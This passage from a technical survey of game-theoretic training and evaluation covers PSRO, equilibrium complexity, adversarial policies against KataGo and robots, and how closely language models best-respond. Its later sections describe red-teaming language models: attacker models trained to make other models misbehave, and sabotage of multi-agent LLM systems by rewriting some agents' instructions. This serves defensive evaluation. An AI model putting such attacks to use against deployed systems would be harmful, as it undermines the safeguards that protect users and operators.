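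2. Use these estimates to choose a meta-strategy for each player, which is a probability distribution over its policies. It may be an equilibrium strategy of the restricted game or come from some other rule, such as regret minimisation.
3. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents who draw their policies from their own meta-strategies.
4. Add the new policies, estimate the missing payoffs, and return to step 2 until the players gain little from new policies or the computing budget runs out.

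### Where PSRO goes wrong

If training fails to find a policy that gains anything, PSRO stops improving, even if a much better response exists. The gains of the trained policies then understate the true NashConv, just as a failed search understates exploitability.

PSRO can also take very many iterations. Consider a game in which two players each name a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and the player with the higher number wins 1 divided by the difference between the two numbers. The best response to any number below 1,000 is the next number up. Starting from 1, PSRO moves up by only one number per iteration, even with exact best responses, and NashConv stays at 2 for 999 iterations before dropping to 0. In a sequential game, an equilibrium may have to mix a large fraction of the exponentially many pure strategies. Stephen McAleer and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with a variant that mixes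 the policies' choices separately at each information state.

Exploitability can even rise before the process converges. Suppose scissors beats paper by 2 points and the other payoffs stay the same. Starting from rock, NashConv goes 2, 4, 0, so stopping after adding one strategy is worse than adding none. This happens because the restricted equilibrium in step 2 is safe only against strategies already in the set. In 2022 McAleer and colleagues proposed choosing the mixture with the best worst case against all the opponent's strategies in the full game. With rock and paper available, that mixture plays each half the time. Scissors then wins only 0.5 on average, and NashConv goes 2, 1, 0. In a large game, finding this mixture also depends on a good best responder.

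Training usually takes the most computation, because standard PSRO trains a separate policy for every player at every iteration. Earlier variants trained several policies in parallel or let them share one neural network. Bighashdel and colleagues instead have all players play their meta-strategies together and train every player's new policy on the same recorded games.

The simplest version of this worked in Kuhn poker but not in the larger Leduc poker, where NashConv soon stopped falling. A good response often uses actions that the current meta-strategies rarely take, so the recorded games contain little evidence about those actions. Bighashdel and colleagues therefore had each player follow the policy under training with probability δ while collecting games. With δ = 0.5, the method came close to standard PSRO after 100 iterations, using half as many training games. Training the policies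 separately in every tenth iteration closed the remaining gap. Exploring with random actions helped less, and above δ = 0.4 it was worse than not exploring.

They also proved a bound for two-player zero-sum games. If payoffs span a range R and each trained policy is within ε of a best response to the opponents it trained against, then no player can gain more than ε + 2Rδ by switching strategy when the method stops. At δ = 0.5, the best-performing setting, the bound is ε + R, which is uninformative because no player can gain more than R in any case. The evidence for that setting therefore comes from the experiments, which used three random seeds.

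*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li et al., 2026) replaces reinforcement learning with a language model that writes each new policy as a program. The model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the rules and either the source code of the opponents in the current meta-strategy or a description of what they do. The new program then plays against those opponents. In one variant, the model rewrites a losing program up to ten times. Another uses AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly modifies many programs and keeps the better ones.

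The results were tested in 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs, most of them from old competitions. A player that always chose at random would average zero against each program, so the test rewards players that also exploit weak opponents.

| Method | Average winnings | Largest average loss to one program |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, one attempt from descriptions | 130.2 | 66.7 |
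| Language model, rewriting, with opponents' code | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| Language model with AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 |
| Contextual regret minimisation (earlier study) | 164.8 | 16.3 |

All the language model variants did far better than PSRO with neural networks, and people can read the policies they produced. But that baseline was weak, and an earlier regret-minimising agent beat every variant on both measures. The code of some competition winners has also been public for years, so the language model may have drawn on existing solutions to this problem. The largest loss to any of the 43 fixed programs is again only a lower bound on exploitability.

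### Limits on learning rules

Fictitious play and regret matching are both uncoupled, meaning that a player adjusts its strategy using its own payoffs and the other players' behaviour, but not their payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game if each player's next adjustment depends only on the players' current strategies. This is consistent with matching pennies, where a player's equilibrium probabilities depend on the opponent's payoffs, which an uncoupled rule cannot use.

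Jason Milionis, Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues showed in 2023 that, for some games, no continuous deterministic rule that turns the players' current strategies into their next ones converges to Nash equilibria from every starting point, even if it uses everyone's payoffs. These games are special cases, and a small change in payoffs would turn one into a game that this proof doesn't cover. They also proved a similar result for approximate equilibria with a small enough error, which holds for a whole range of games.

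Rules that search at random can get around these theorems by trying strategies until nobody wants to switch. But Hart and Yishay Mansour proved in 2010 that the number of rounds an uncoupled rule needs to reach an exact equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players.

Zero-sum games avoid these problems only when payoffs have a simple form. In the games so far, a player's expected payoff is an average over its actions. If the strategies are settings of a neural network, a player may reach a point where no small change helps but a large one would. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Piliouras, 2026) studies such local equilibria in zero-sum games where each player chooses numbers within fixed limits. In one example, the local equilibria form a closed loop and one separate point. No continuous deterministic rule that stays put at every local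 equilibrium can both make this set stable and converge to it from every starting point. The players' possible choices form a solid box, and such a rule would have to pull that box onto a set with a hole, which is impossible without tearing it.

### PPAD and the cost of computing an equilibrium

A central computer with access to everyone's payoffs does not have to follow a learning rule, but it faces a different obstacle, which researchers describe using a problem called End of the Line. The problem involves a huge collection of points, each with at most one arrow leading in and one leading out, so they form separate paths and loops. Given the start of one path, the task is to find another point where a path starts or ends. One must exist, because a finite path has an end. But each point is named by m bits, so there can be 2ᵐ points, and the arrows are given only by two circuits that calculate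 the next and previous point. Following the path may take exponentially many steps, and nobody knows an efficient shortcut.

The class PPAD contains the problems that we can efficiently translate into End of the Line. Finding an equilibrium is one of them, and the Lemke–Howson algorithm for two players follows a path of this kind. PPAD-complete problems are as hard as any in the class. The usual theory of NP-hardness does not fit the problem of finding an equilibrium, because it deals with questions whose answer may be no, and an equilibrium always exists.

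Payoffs here lie between 0 and 1, and in an ε-approximate equilibrium no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. *Pure-Circuit* (2022) recounts that Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-complete when ε is exponentially small. Chen, Deng and Teng then showed that the problem stays hard when ε shrinks only polynomially as the game grows. Finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player game is also PPAD-complete. With three or more players, an exact equilibrium may need irrational probabilities, so the PPAD results for those games concern approximate equilibria.

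The two-player problem, with n actions per player, is easier if a fixed error ε, such as 0.01, is allowed. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta observed in 2003 that if each player draws a sample of about log n / ε² actions from its equilibrium strategy and mixes evenly over the sample, each of the opponent's actions earns nearly the same as before. A program can therefore find an approximate equilibrium by trying all pairs of samples of this size. This takes n^O(log n) steps, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential.

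Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, showed that no algorithm can do much better if "ETH for PPAD" holds. This is the assumption that End of the Line takes 2^Ω̃(n) steps when the circuits have size n, where the tilde means that the exponent may fall short of n by logarithmic factors. He turned such a problem into a game with about 2^√n actions per player. For some fixed ε, an algorithm much faster than that of Lipton and colleagues would then solve End of the Line faster than the assumption allows. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) extends this bound to every fixed ε below 1, for games with a constant number of players.

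### What the refutation of ETH changes

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, states that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the new running time as roughly 2^O(n log log n / √log n), whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes the hypothesis.

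Only the equilibrium results that assumed ETH for 3-SAT lose their support. Most concern finding an approximate equilibrium with an additional property. For example, *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani, 2016) used ETH to show that finding one with nearly the highest possible total payoff takes n^Ω̃(log n) steps. Since ETH is false, the proof does not establish this bound, although, as Fortnow points out, the consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true.

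A slightly weaker bound follows from an older assumption. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990 and proves it equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms are too slow to contradict it. Brunner and colleagues also show how to carry lower bounds over from ETH, and we can apply their method here. Proofs of this kind turn a 3-SAT problem into a game with about N = 2^√n actions per player. An algorithm that took N^((log N)^(1−ε)) steps on such games would solve 3-SAT in about 2^(n^(1−ε/2)) steps and refute the Satisfiability Hypothesis. So a polynomial-time algorithm remains unlikely, and the old exponent of log N drops only to (log N)^(1−ε), for ε as small as we like.

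The new algorithm also limits how strong ETH for PPAD can be, although that is a separate assumption. We can write the condition that a point is the end of a path as a 3-SAT problem with roughly one variable per gate of the circuits, so the algorithm solves End of the Line in at most about 2^O(n log log n / √log n) steps. This exponent is smaller than n by less than a factor of √log n, and the tilde in Rubinstein's assumption allows for such factors. The algorithm therefore doesn't contradict his assumption or affect his bound, but a version of the assumption without the tilde would now be false.

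However, there is now less reason to trust the assumption. Rubinstein thought a refutation unlikely because algorithms that treat the two circuits as black boxes need exponential time, and he noted that researchers widely relied on ETH for 3-SAT. That reliance no longer supports the assumption, and the black-box bounds don't apply to an algorithm that examines the circuits' gates, as a 3-SAT algorithm does.

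The PPAD-completeness results do not depend on ETH, and neither does another of Rubinstein's theorems. It shows that for some fixed ε, an algorithm that can only look up payoffs needs 2^Ω(n) lookups to find an approximate equilibrium among n players. The refutation also does not speed up equilibrium computation in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store.

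## Testing a trained agent by training an opponent against it

In a two-player zero-sum game, nobody can exploit an equilibrium strategy, but self-play with neural networks does not guarantee that an agent reaches one. Researchers can look for weaknesses by training a new opponent, the attacker, against the finished agent, which they call the victim. They call the attacker's strategy an adversarial policy. The test has five steps:

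1. Freeze the victim, so that training the attacker is an ordinary single-agent problem.
2. Decide what the attacker may observe and how much computation it may use. It might see only the victim's moves, or also the outputs or weights of the victim's neural network.
3. Train the attacker to win, several times and with different settings.
4. Play new games with the strongest attacker to confirm its win rate.
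5. Find out why it wins. It may exploit a specific weakness, or it may simply be the better player.

The third step takes more work than it might seem, because a single failed attack is poor evidence of safety. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) compares five agents under 432 versions of an attack that disturbs the agent's observations. Attack settings that worked well against one defence often failed against others. The paper recommends reporting the agent's worst result, or its average result against the most damaging few per cent of attackers.

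### Simulated robots

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) ran this test on simulated robots that had learned two-player games through self-play. In one game, a humanoid runner must get past a blocker to reach a finish line. The attacker could see the victim's actions but not its network weights. It trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent of the victim's training.

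A normal blocker stopped the runner in 47 per cent of games. The attacker stopped the runner in 86 per cent without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Two checks helped to explain why the attacker won. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of games, so strange behaviour alone was not enough. Gleave and colleagues then hid the opponent's position from the runner by replacing it with a fixed, typical value. The runner now beat the attacker 99 per cent of the time, although it lost more often to the normal blocker (78 per cent instead of 47). The attacker therefore won by affecting what the runner observed, not by getting in its way.

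The method worked less well in sumo wrestling, where a player who falls loses immediately. The attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the attacker did worse than normal opponents. The attacker also did poorly against four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because fewer of the numbers the victim observes describe the attacker's body (15 instead of 24), though a four-legged robot is also harder to topple.

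### KataGo

None of those robots matched human ability, so their weaknesses might have come from a general lack of skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Their attacker could query KataGo's network but not read its weights, and it used the network to predict KataGo's replies when searching ahead. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

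The first attacker took 0.13 per cent as much compute to train as KataGo and won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass while the attacker still had stones in KataGo's territory. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game, and won because the computer scoring rule leaves dead stones on the board. It is therefore debatable whether KataGo really lost. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games.

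A second attacker, trained against the repaired version of KataGo, wins without relying on the scoring rule. In Go, a group of stones is captured when it has no empty points next to it. The attacker leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Until shortly before the capture, often until one move before, KataGo usually predicts its own win with over 99 per cent confidence.

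This attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo did not search. It also won 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched ten million positions, which takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Human amateurs beat the attacker easily, so it was exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo rather than playing Go better.

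Other programs share the weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, even though its search still modelled its opponent as KataGo. A Go expert on the team learned the attacker's method by studying its games, then, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Other players have since used the method against several other leading programs.

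### Average and worst-case strength

The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. In ordinary play, humans need the advantage. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (2026), in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. Shin received a two-stone handicap, and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds.

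These results measure different things. If d(s₂) is the share of games played against strategy s₂, an agent's average and worst-case strength are

average(s₁) = Σ d(s₂) · u₁(s₁, s₂),

worst case(s₁) = min over s₂ of u₁(s₁, s₂).

An agent's average result depends on the choice of opponents, and a strategy that none of them uses has no effect on the average. A superhuman record against people therefore doesn't show how exploitable an agent is. Direct matches between programs can mislead in the same way. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that card-game agents closely matched head to head were 28 points apart against a trained best responder. Part of that gap may be chance, because there was only one training run per defence.

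In games like chess and Go, exploitability can be the same for a strong program and one that always resigns. Wang and colleagues assumed that KataGo had weaknesses, since perfect play in Go is infeasible. They wanted to know how hard those weaknesses were to find.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, measure a program's robustness by the least computation needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games against it while using no more computation per move. This is zero for a program that always resigns. For a 50 per cent win rate, it is at most the computation used to train the program, because an attacker could repeat that training and win half the games. An experiment gives only an upper limit, since an attack that needs less computation may exist.

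A report of an attack should give the attacker's win rate and the amount of training used to reach it. It should also state what the attacker could observe, how much the victim searched and how many attempts failed.

Tseng and colleagues also ask whether an agent makes blunders that lose the game and that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. KataGo does, because it loses to the ring attack, which an amateur can defeat by first capturing the small group inside the ring.

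### Repairs and new attackers

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games, and later a few tenths of a per cent, from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker had stopped winning, taking none of 50 games when KataGo searched 32 positions per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

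Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this repair and tried two others. In one, they alternately trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new Go program that used a transformer, a different kind of neural network. The table shows how newly trained attackers did. Each attacker's training compute is given as a share of the victim's and includes the compute used to train any earlier attacker it started from.

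| Victim | Positions searched per move | Attacker's training cost | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any repair, 2022 | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| The same | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| The same | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| The same | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 5% | 81% |
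| The same | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| The same | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

Wang and colleagues had put the cost of the original attack at 14 per cent; 10 per cent is the later estimate.

The repairs made attacks harder, especially when the victim searched more, but none stopped new attackers. Most still used some form of ring attack. The exception, which won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version, got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating positions stopped it from recapturing. This attack worked less well against deeper search.

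The nine rounds also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The unrepaired 2022 version won 66 per cent of games against the repaired one when both searched 4,096 positions.

The transformer tested one explanation for the weakness. In a 2023 comment on the post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer suggested that its network counts a group's empty neighbouring points by passing information from stone to stone. This works in more than 99.9 per cent of cases but fails on rings, which were too rare in training for the network to correct the error. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, whereas a transformer can relate distant points directly.

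The transformer program still lost to ring attacks. Even the original attacker, which had never played it, won 2.5 per cent of games when the program searched 512 positions. So convolution is not the only cause of the weakness, though a shortage of ring positions in self-play may still be one. The attacker's additional training alone used about 73 per cent as much compute as the transformer program's training, a high proportion because the program had trained only briefly.

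Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report that the attack's success rate fell from 70 to 24 per cent against a network that combines both designs. This result is more promising, but they measured it on 24 games from the original attacker and did not train a new one. Defences tested only on fixed attacks look stronger than they are, because defences in machine learning usually counter specific attacks and seldom resist others, as *Position* (2025) notes.

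### When the sequence would end

Repairing a victim against one attacker is a single step in a sequence of best responses. The victim learns a response to the attacker, and a new attacker then learns a response to the repaired victim. In rock-paper-scissors, such a sequence cycles through the three moves.

Gleave and colleagues trained the robot runner further against the attacker. This cut the attacker's win rate to around 10 per cent, but the runner could no longer play well against a normal blocker. Training against both opponents mostly avoided that loss. New attackers then did at least as well against the retrained runner as the first attacker had against the original, this time by tripping the runner up.

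*Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2026) uses a condition called adaptation safety, which requires that a player who adapts to one opponent not become more exploitable than before. A good repair should meet this condition, but beating the old attacker does not show that the repair meets it.

The nine rounds with KataGo did not cycle through the same strategies. Both sides could generally beat their opponents from earlier rounds, and KataGo's training data still included games from all those rounds. Double oracle, which also keeps its old strategies, must eventually end, but Go has far too many strategies for that guarantee to be useful.

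The sequence can end in practice only if each repair works against many attacks that the victim has not yet faced. Here the attackers kept finding new versions of the ring attack, with differences that hardly matter to a human defender. If each repair stops only one version, the process needs about as many rounds as there are versions. Finding new attacks must also take little enough computation to produce them in large numbers, but it took 18 times as much as defending against them. Finally, the victim's network must be able to represent a strategy without such weaknesses.

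A sequence can also seem to end because the attacker's training has failed. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did fairly badly, which could have been mistaken for progress, but the ninth attacker also beat the victims from those rounds.

There was some progress. One attacker, trained from an early starting point, won 81 per cent of games when the final victim searched 512 positions, but only 4 per cent when the victim searched 4,096. Training the attacker for longer did not help.

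Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO, which trains against a growing set of opponents, might find and remove such weaknesses automatically. The evidence so far is mixed. In an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), almost all the agents trained with PSRO or other two-player methods were harder to exploit than an agent trained as a single player. But a new attacker learned to beat every one of them more than half the time.

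### Systems of language models

Language models can be tested in the same way. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes attacker models that learn to make other language models misbehave. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender, while training against many defenders pushed them to look for each one's particular weakness. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), an attacker and a defender train against each other. This cut the success rates of four kinds of attack on two models from 34–62 per cent to 7–25 per cent.

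The test needs adjusting when agents are supposed to cooperate, because an attacker can then do damage by refusing to cooperate. In a coin-collecting game in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), an ordinary attacker reduced every victim's score to zero by collecting no coins, which revealed nothing about the victims. The paper therefore requires the attacker's strategy to be a best response to some possible partner. In a cooking game, such an attacker exposed the victim's expectation that both players would move around each other clockwise.

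Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *MaMa*, allow sabotage but limit how many agents the attacker controls. They study systems in which several language model agents share a task, and treat the design of such a system as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then best-responds to it. The leader chooses the agents, their tools and which agents can communicate. The follower rewrites the instructions of some agents to make the system as unsafe as possible. The leader therefore looks for the design x that maximises

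quality(x) + η · min over attacks a of safety(x, a),

where quality is measured without an attack and η sets the weight of safety.

Language models act as both attacker and designer. The attacker makes 25 attempts on each design, learning from its strongest attacks so far. The designer then revises the system in response to the five strongest. Other language models score quality and safety from 1 to 5. In the main experiments, η was 1 and the attacker controlled one agent. The table gives average safety scores for the five strongest attacks or, where there was no attack, for the five least safe of 25 runs. The initial systems already had two common safeguards.

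| Task | Initial system, no attack | Initial system, attacked | MaMa system, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
| Code generation | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

The improved designs often require three agents for an action: one to request it, one to draft it and one to approve it. Taking over a single agent is then not enough to carry out the action. Quality stayed about the same or improved, and most designs remained safe with up to three compromised agents and with different language models as attackers. However, preparing for more attackers could lower quality. When Nöther and colleagues designed the personal assistant to withstand three compromised agents instead of one, its quality fell from 3.4 to 1.5.

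The attacker here only approximates a best response, and its search, 25 attempts by a language model, is much weaker than the training runs against KataGo. The attacker also cannot change the tools or the communication links. The safety scores are therefore upper bounds on these systems' worst-case safety, and an attacker trained specifically against a finished design might lower them.

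## Measuring whether language models best-respond

A language model is not guaranteed to best-respond in a game. It learns mainly from human text and from feedback on its answers, whereas a poker or Go program trains on the game it will play. Predictions that assume best responses apply to a language model agent only to the extent that it plays them, so researchers have to measure how closely its play matches best responses.

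They use four main measurements, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

| Measurement | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Loss against an exact best response | It requires the model's probability for every action, and a game small enough to solve. A low loss does not show that the model can exploit a weak opponent. |
| Result against an equilibrium player | An exploitable model can still break even. |
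| Match with the equilibrium's probabilities | It ignores the order of moves, so a predictable player can match perfectly. |
| Depth of reasoning about others | The best depth depends on the opponent, so deeper reasoning can earn less. |

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) gives an example of the third problem. In some of its games of matching pennies, both models played heads and tails in exactly the equilibrium proportions, but one model won every round.

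### Newly generated betting games

The solution to a well-known game such as Kuhn poker may be in a language model's training data. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by generating new two-player zero-sum card games with betting and hidden information. In one of them, each player holds three cards from a deck of eight, may peek at one of the opponent's cards at the risk of paying a chip, and loses points for holding Kings.

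Twelve models played 40,412 matches on 50 of these games. They received the rules and were told to win as many chips as possible. Each match was a single deal and the models kept no memory of earlier ones, so they could hardly learn about an opponent. GPT-6 Astra came first, averaging 0.72 chips per game more than the average model, and Llama 3.3 70B came last, averaging 2.56 fewer.

Matches between models only rank them against each other. To compare models with perfect play, Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of the games, and ten models played 1,080 matches against the equilibrium strategy. The five frontier models lost an average of 0.004 chips per deal, with a 95 per cent interval from a loss of 0.24 to a gain of 0.28. The three weakest models lost 0.88.

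No player can expect to win anything from an equilibrium player when results are averaged over both seats, and every action that is not a best response to that player loses something on average. A model that breaks even must therefore choose best responses nearly all the time. Counts of individual decisions support this, as the frontier models chose an action with no expected loss 98 per cent of the time in the easiest third of the games and 93 per cent in the hardest third. The corresponding figures for the weakest models were 89 and 69 per cent. Only two of the 16 hardest games were small enough to score, so the evidence for near-perfect play comes mostly from the easier games.

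### Why a model that breaks even can be exploitable

Against an equilibrium player, every action in the equilibrium mixture has the same expected payoff. A model can therefore do as well by always choosing one of these actions as by mixing, although only mixing would protect it from other opponents.

In Kuhn poker, a cautious second player's strategy is to bet or call only with K, without ever mixing. This strategy earns the full 1/18 per hand against an equilibrium first player, but loses 1/6 per hand against a best response to it.

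Shadarevian and colleagues gave each model the same prompt ten times at each decision point where the equilibrium randomises between actions. The strongest models nearly always chose the equilibrium's more common action, and GPT-6 Astra varied its answer at only 9 per cent of these points. They conclude that no model randomises as the equilibrium does. The evidence is weaker for some models. The interval for GPT-5.4's distance from the equilibrium probabilities just reaches zero, and several Google models ran with a fixed random seed, which made their ten answers repeat.

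A best responder could gain only a little from this predictability in the solved games, about 0.02 chips per deal from GPT-6 Astra, 0.06 from the top models on average and 0.13 from the weakest. These figures assume that the model plays the equilibrium strategy everywhere else, so they leave out its other mistakes, and they don't cover the larger games. An opponent would also need to know the model's habits, which it might learn, but only over more than one deal.

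Equilibrium play can be a poor response to a weak opponent. In a game with three cards, GPT-6 Astra worked out that the equilibrium strategy was to bluff with probability 9/13 when holding J. It then bluffed against Llama 3.3 70B, which called every time, so GPT-6 Astra lost six chips per bluff.

### Responding to a known opponent

A more direct test of best-responding removes the need to guess what the opponent will do. Shadarevian and colleagues had three models write complete strategy programs for 20 games. Other models then played against these programs, with or without the program in their prompt. Seeing the program raised winnings by 0.72 chips per game on average, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.19 to 1.30.

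For five of the games, the researchers also calculated the exact best response to each program. The table gives the models' results on a scale from 0 (the worst possible response) to 1 (the best).

| Model | Program hidden | Program disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores above 1 are due to luck in the deals. The two stronger models played almost exactly a best response once they knew the opponent's strategy, so most of their shortfall against hidden programs came from not knowing it. Llama did no better with the program than without it.

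### Where smaller models go wrong

Other studies from 2026 look more closely at the mistakes, mostly in smaller or older models. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B zero-sum payoff tables and asked for both players' equilibrium probabilities. The model solved familiar games perfectly when given their names. On random tables without names, it succeeded in 34 per cent of games with two actions each, 18 per cent with three and 2 per cent with five, even though the researchers counted the best of four answers. Always choosing the action with the best worst case would have succeeded in 72 per cent of the two-action games.

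Nie and colleagues call this first regime lookup, because the model recalls answers instead of calculating them. Training on solved games with two or three actions moved it into a regime of approximate calculation, with 61 per cent success on unseen five-action games. Success fell to 7 per cent on games with twelve actions per player. The trained model could still solve a three-action game when the table was padded to twelve actions with ones that no sensible player would use, so the length of the table was not the obstacle. Nie and colleagues call this last regime an output failure, but the test does not rule out that larger games are simply harder to solve.

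A model may also fail to use what it has observed. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in repeated games against an opponent who chose between two actions with fixed probabilities. They trained a linear predictor to estimate those probabilities from each model's activations and calculated the best response to the estimate. In about 95 per cent of games, this response would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama achieved only 34 per cent of the possible improvement over random choice.

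The researchers describe the estimate as the model's internal belief. That may overstate it, because a predictor given only the raw history of moves estimated the opponent's probabilities almost as well. The main result doesn't depend on this description, because the prompt contained enough information for a much better choice and the models did not make it. One reason was a preference for the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the better action, but gave B a much lower probability when B was better. The models also had to answer with only a single letter. In GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, the gap largely closed in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

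Level-k reasoning offers a way to measure how many steps ahead a model thinks. A level-0 player follows a simple rule without thinking about others, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, and so on:

aₖ = BR(aₖ₋₁).

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) presents games designed so that each level of reasoning, up to at least level 9, leads to a different action. In one game, two players each name a number from 50 to 70 and receive that many points. A player gets 24 extra points for naming two less than the other player, or 8 for naming one less. A level-0 player names 70, a level-1 player names 68, a level-2 player names 66, and a level-10 player names 50.

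When the prompt described the opponent's level, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro chose the correct action in 71 to 93 per cent of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41 to 54 per cent, usually because it stopped one level short. The best responses it did calculate were correct.

The models had more trouble when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves. Accuracy was 80 to 91 per cent in the number game above, but 10 to 18 per cent in an auction and below 3 per cent in a bargaining game. Against a level-0 opponent, where a single best response was enough, the models often predicted the opponent's move correctly but then reasoned several steps too far. A model that can calculate many levels can therefore still fail to choose the right one.

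### Cooperation and punishment

Repeated games and games with partly shared interests add another difficulty, because the best action in a single round may be a poor strategy for the whole game. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, studied older models, including GPT-4, in ten-round games. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 8 if they cooperate and 5 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player gets 0. After one programmed opponent defected in the first round, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, even though the opponent cooperated in every later round.

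This is a best response, even though it looks unforgiving, because defecting against this opponent earns 10 per round instead of 8. GPT-4 defected in every round when the researchers told it in advance how the opponent would behave.

GPT-4 did worse in a game called Battle of the Sexes, where two players gain only if they choose the same option. One option pays 10 to GPT-4 and 7 to its partner, and the other pays the reverse. Against a partner who alternated between the options, GPT-4 kept choosing the one that paid it 10 and earned an average of 5 per round, when following the alternation would have earned it 8.5. When asked, GPT-4 predicted the partner's moves correctly from round 5 onwards, which was enough information to do better. Akata and colleagues improved its coordination by asking it to predict the partner's move before each choice.

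More recent models differ greatly in how often they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

A high rate of cooperation does not by itself show a failure to best-respond. Affonso's standard Prisoner's Dilemma lasts ten rounds. Each round gives both players 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Against the opponents that played tit for tat, always defecting scores 14 and always cooperating scores 30. The best response is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, which scores 32. GPT-5 Nano always defected, which would be a best response if each round were a separate game but is a bad strategy against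 tit for tat.

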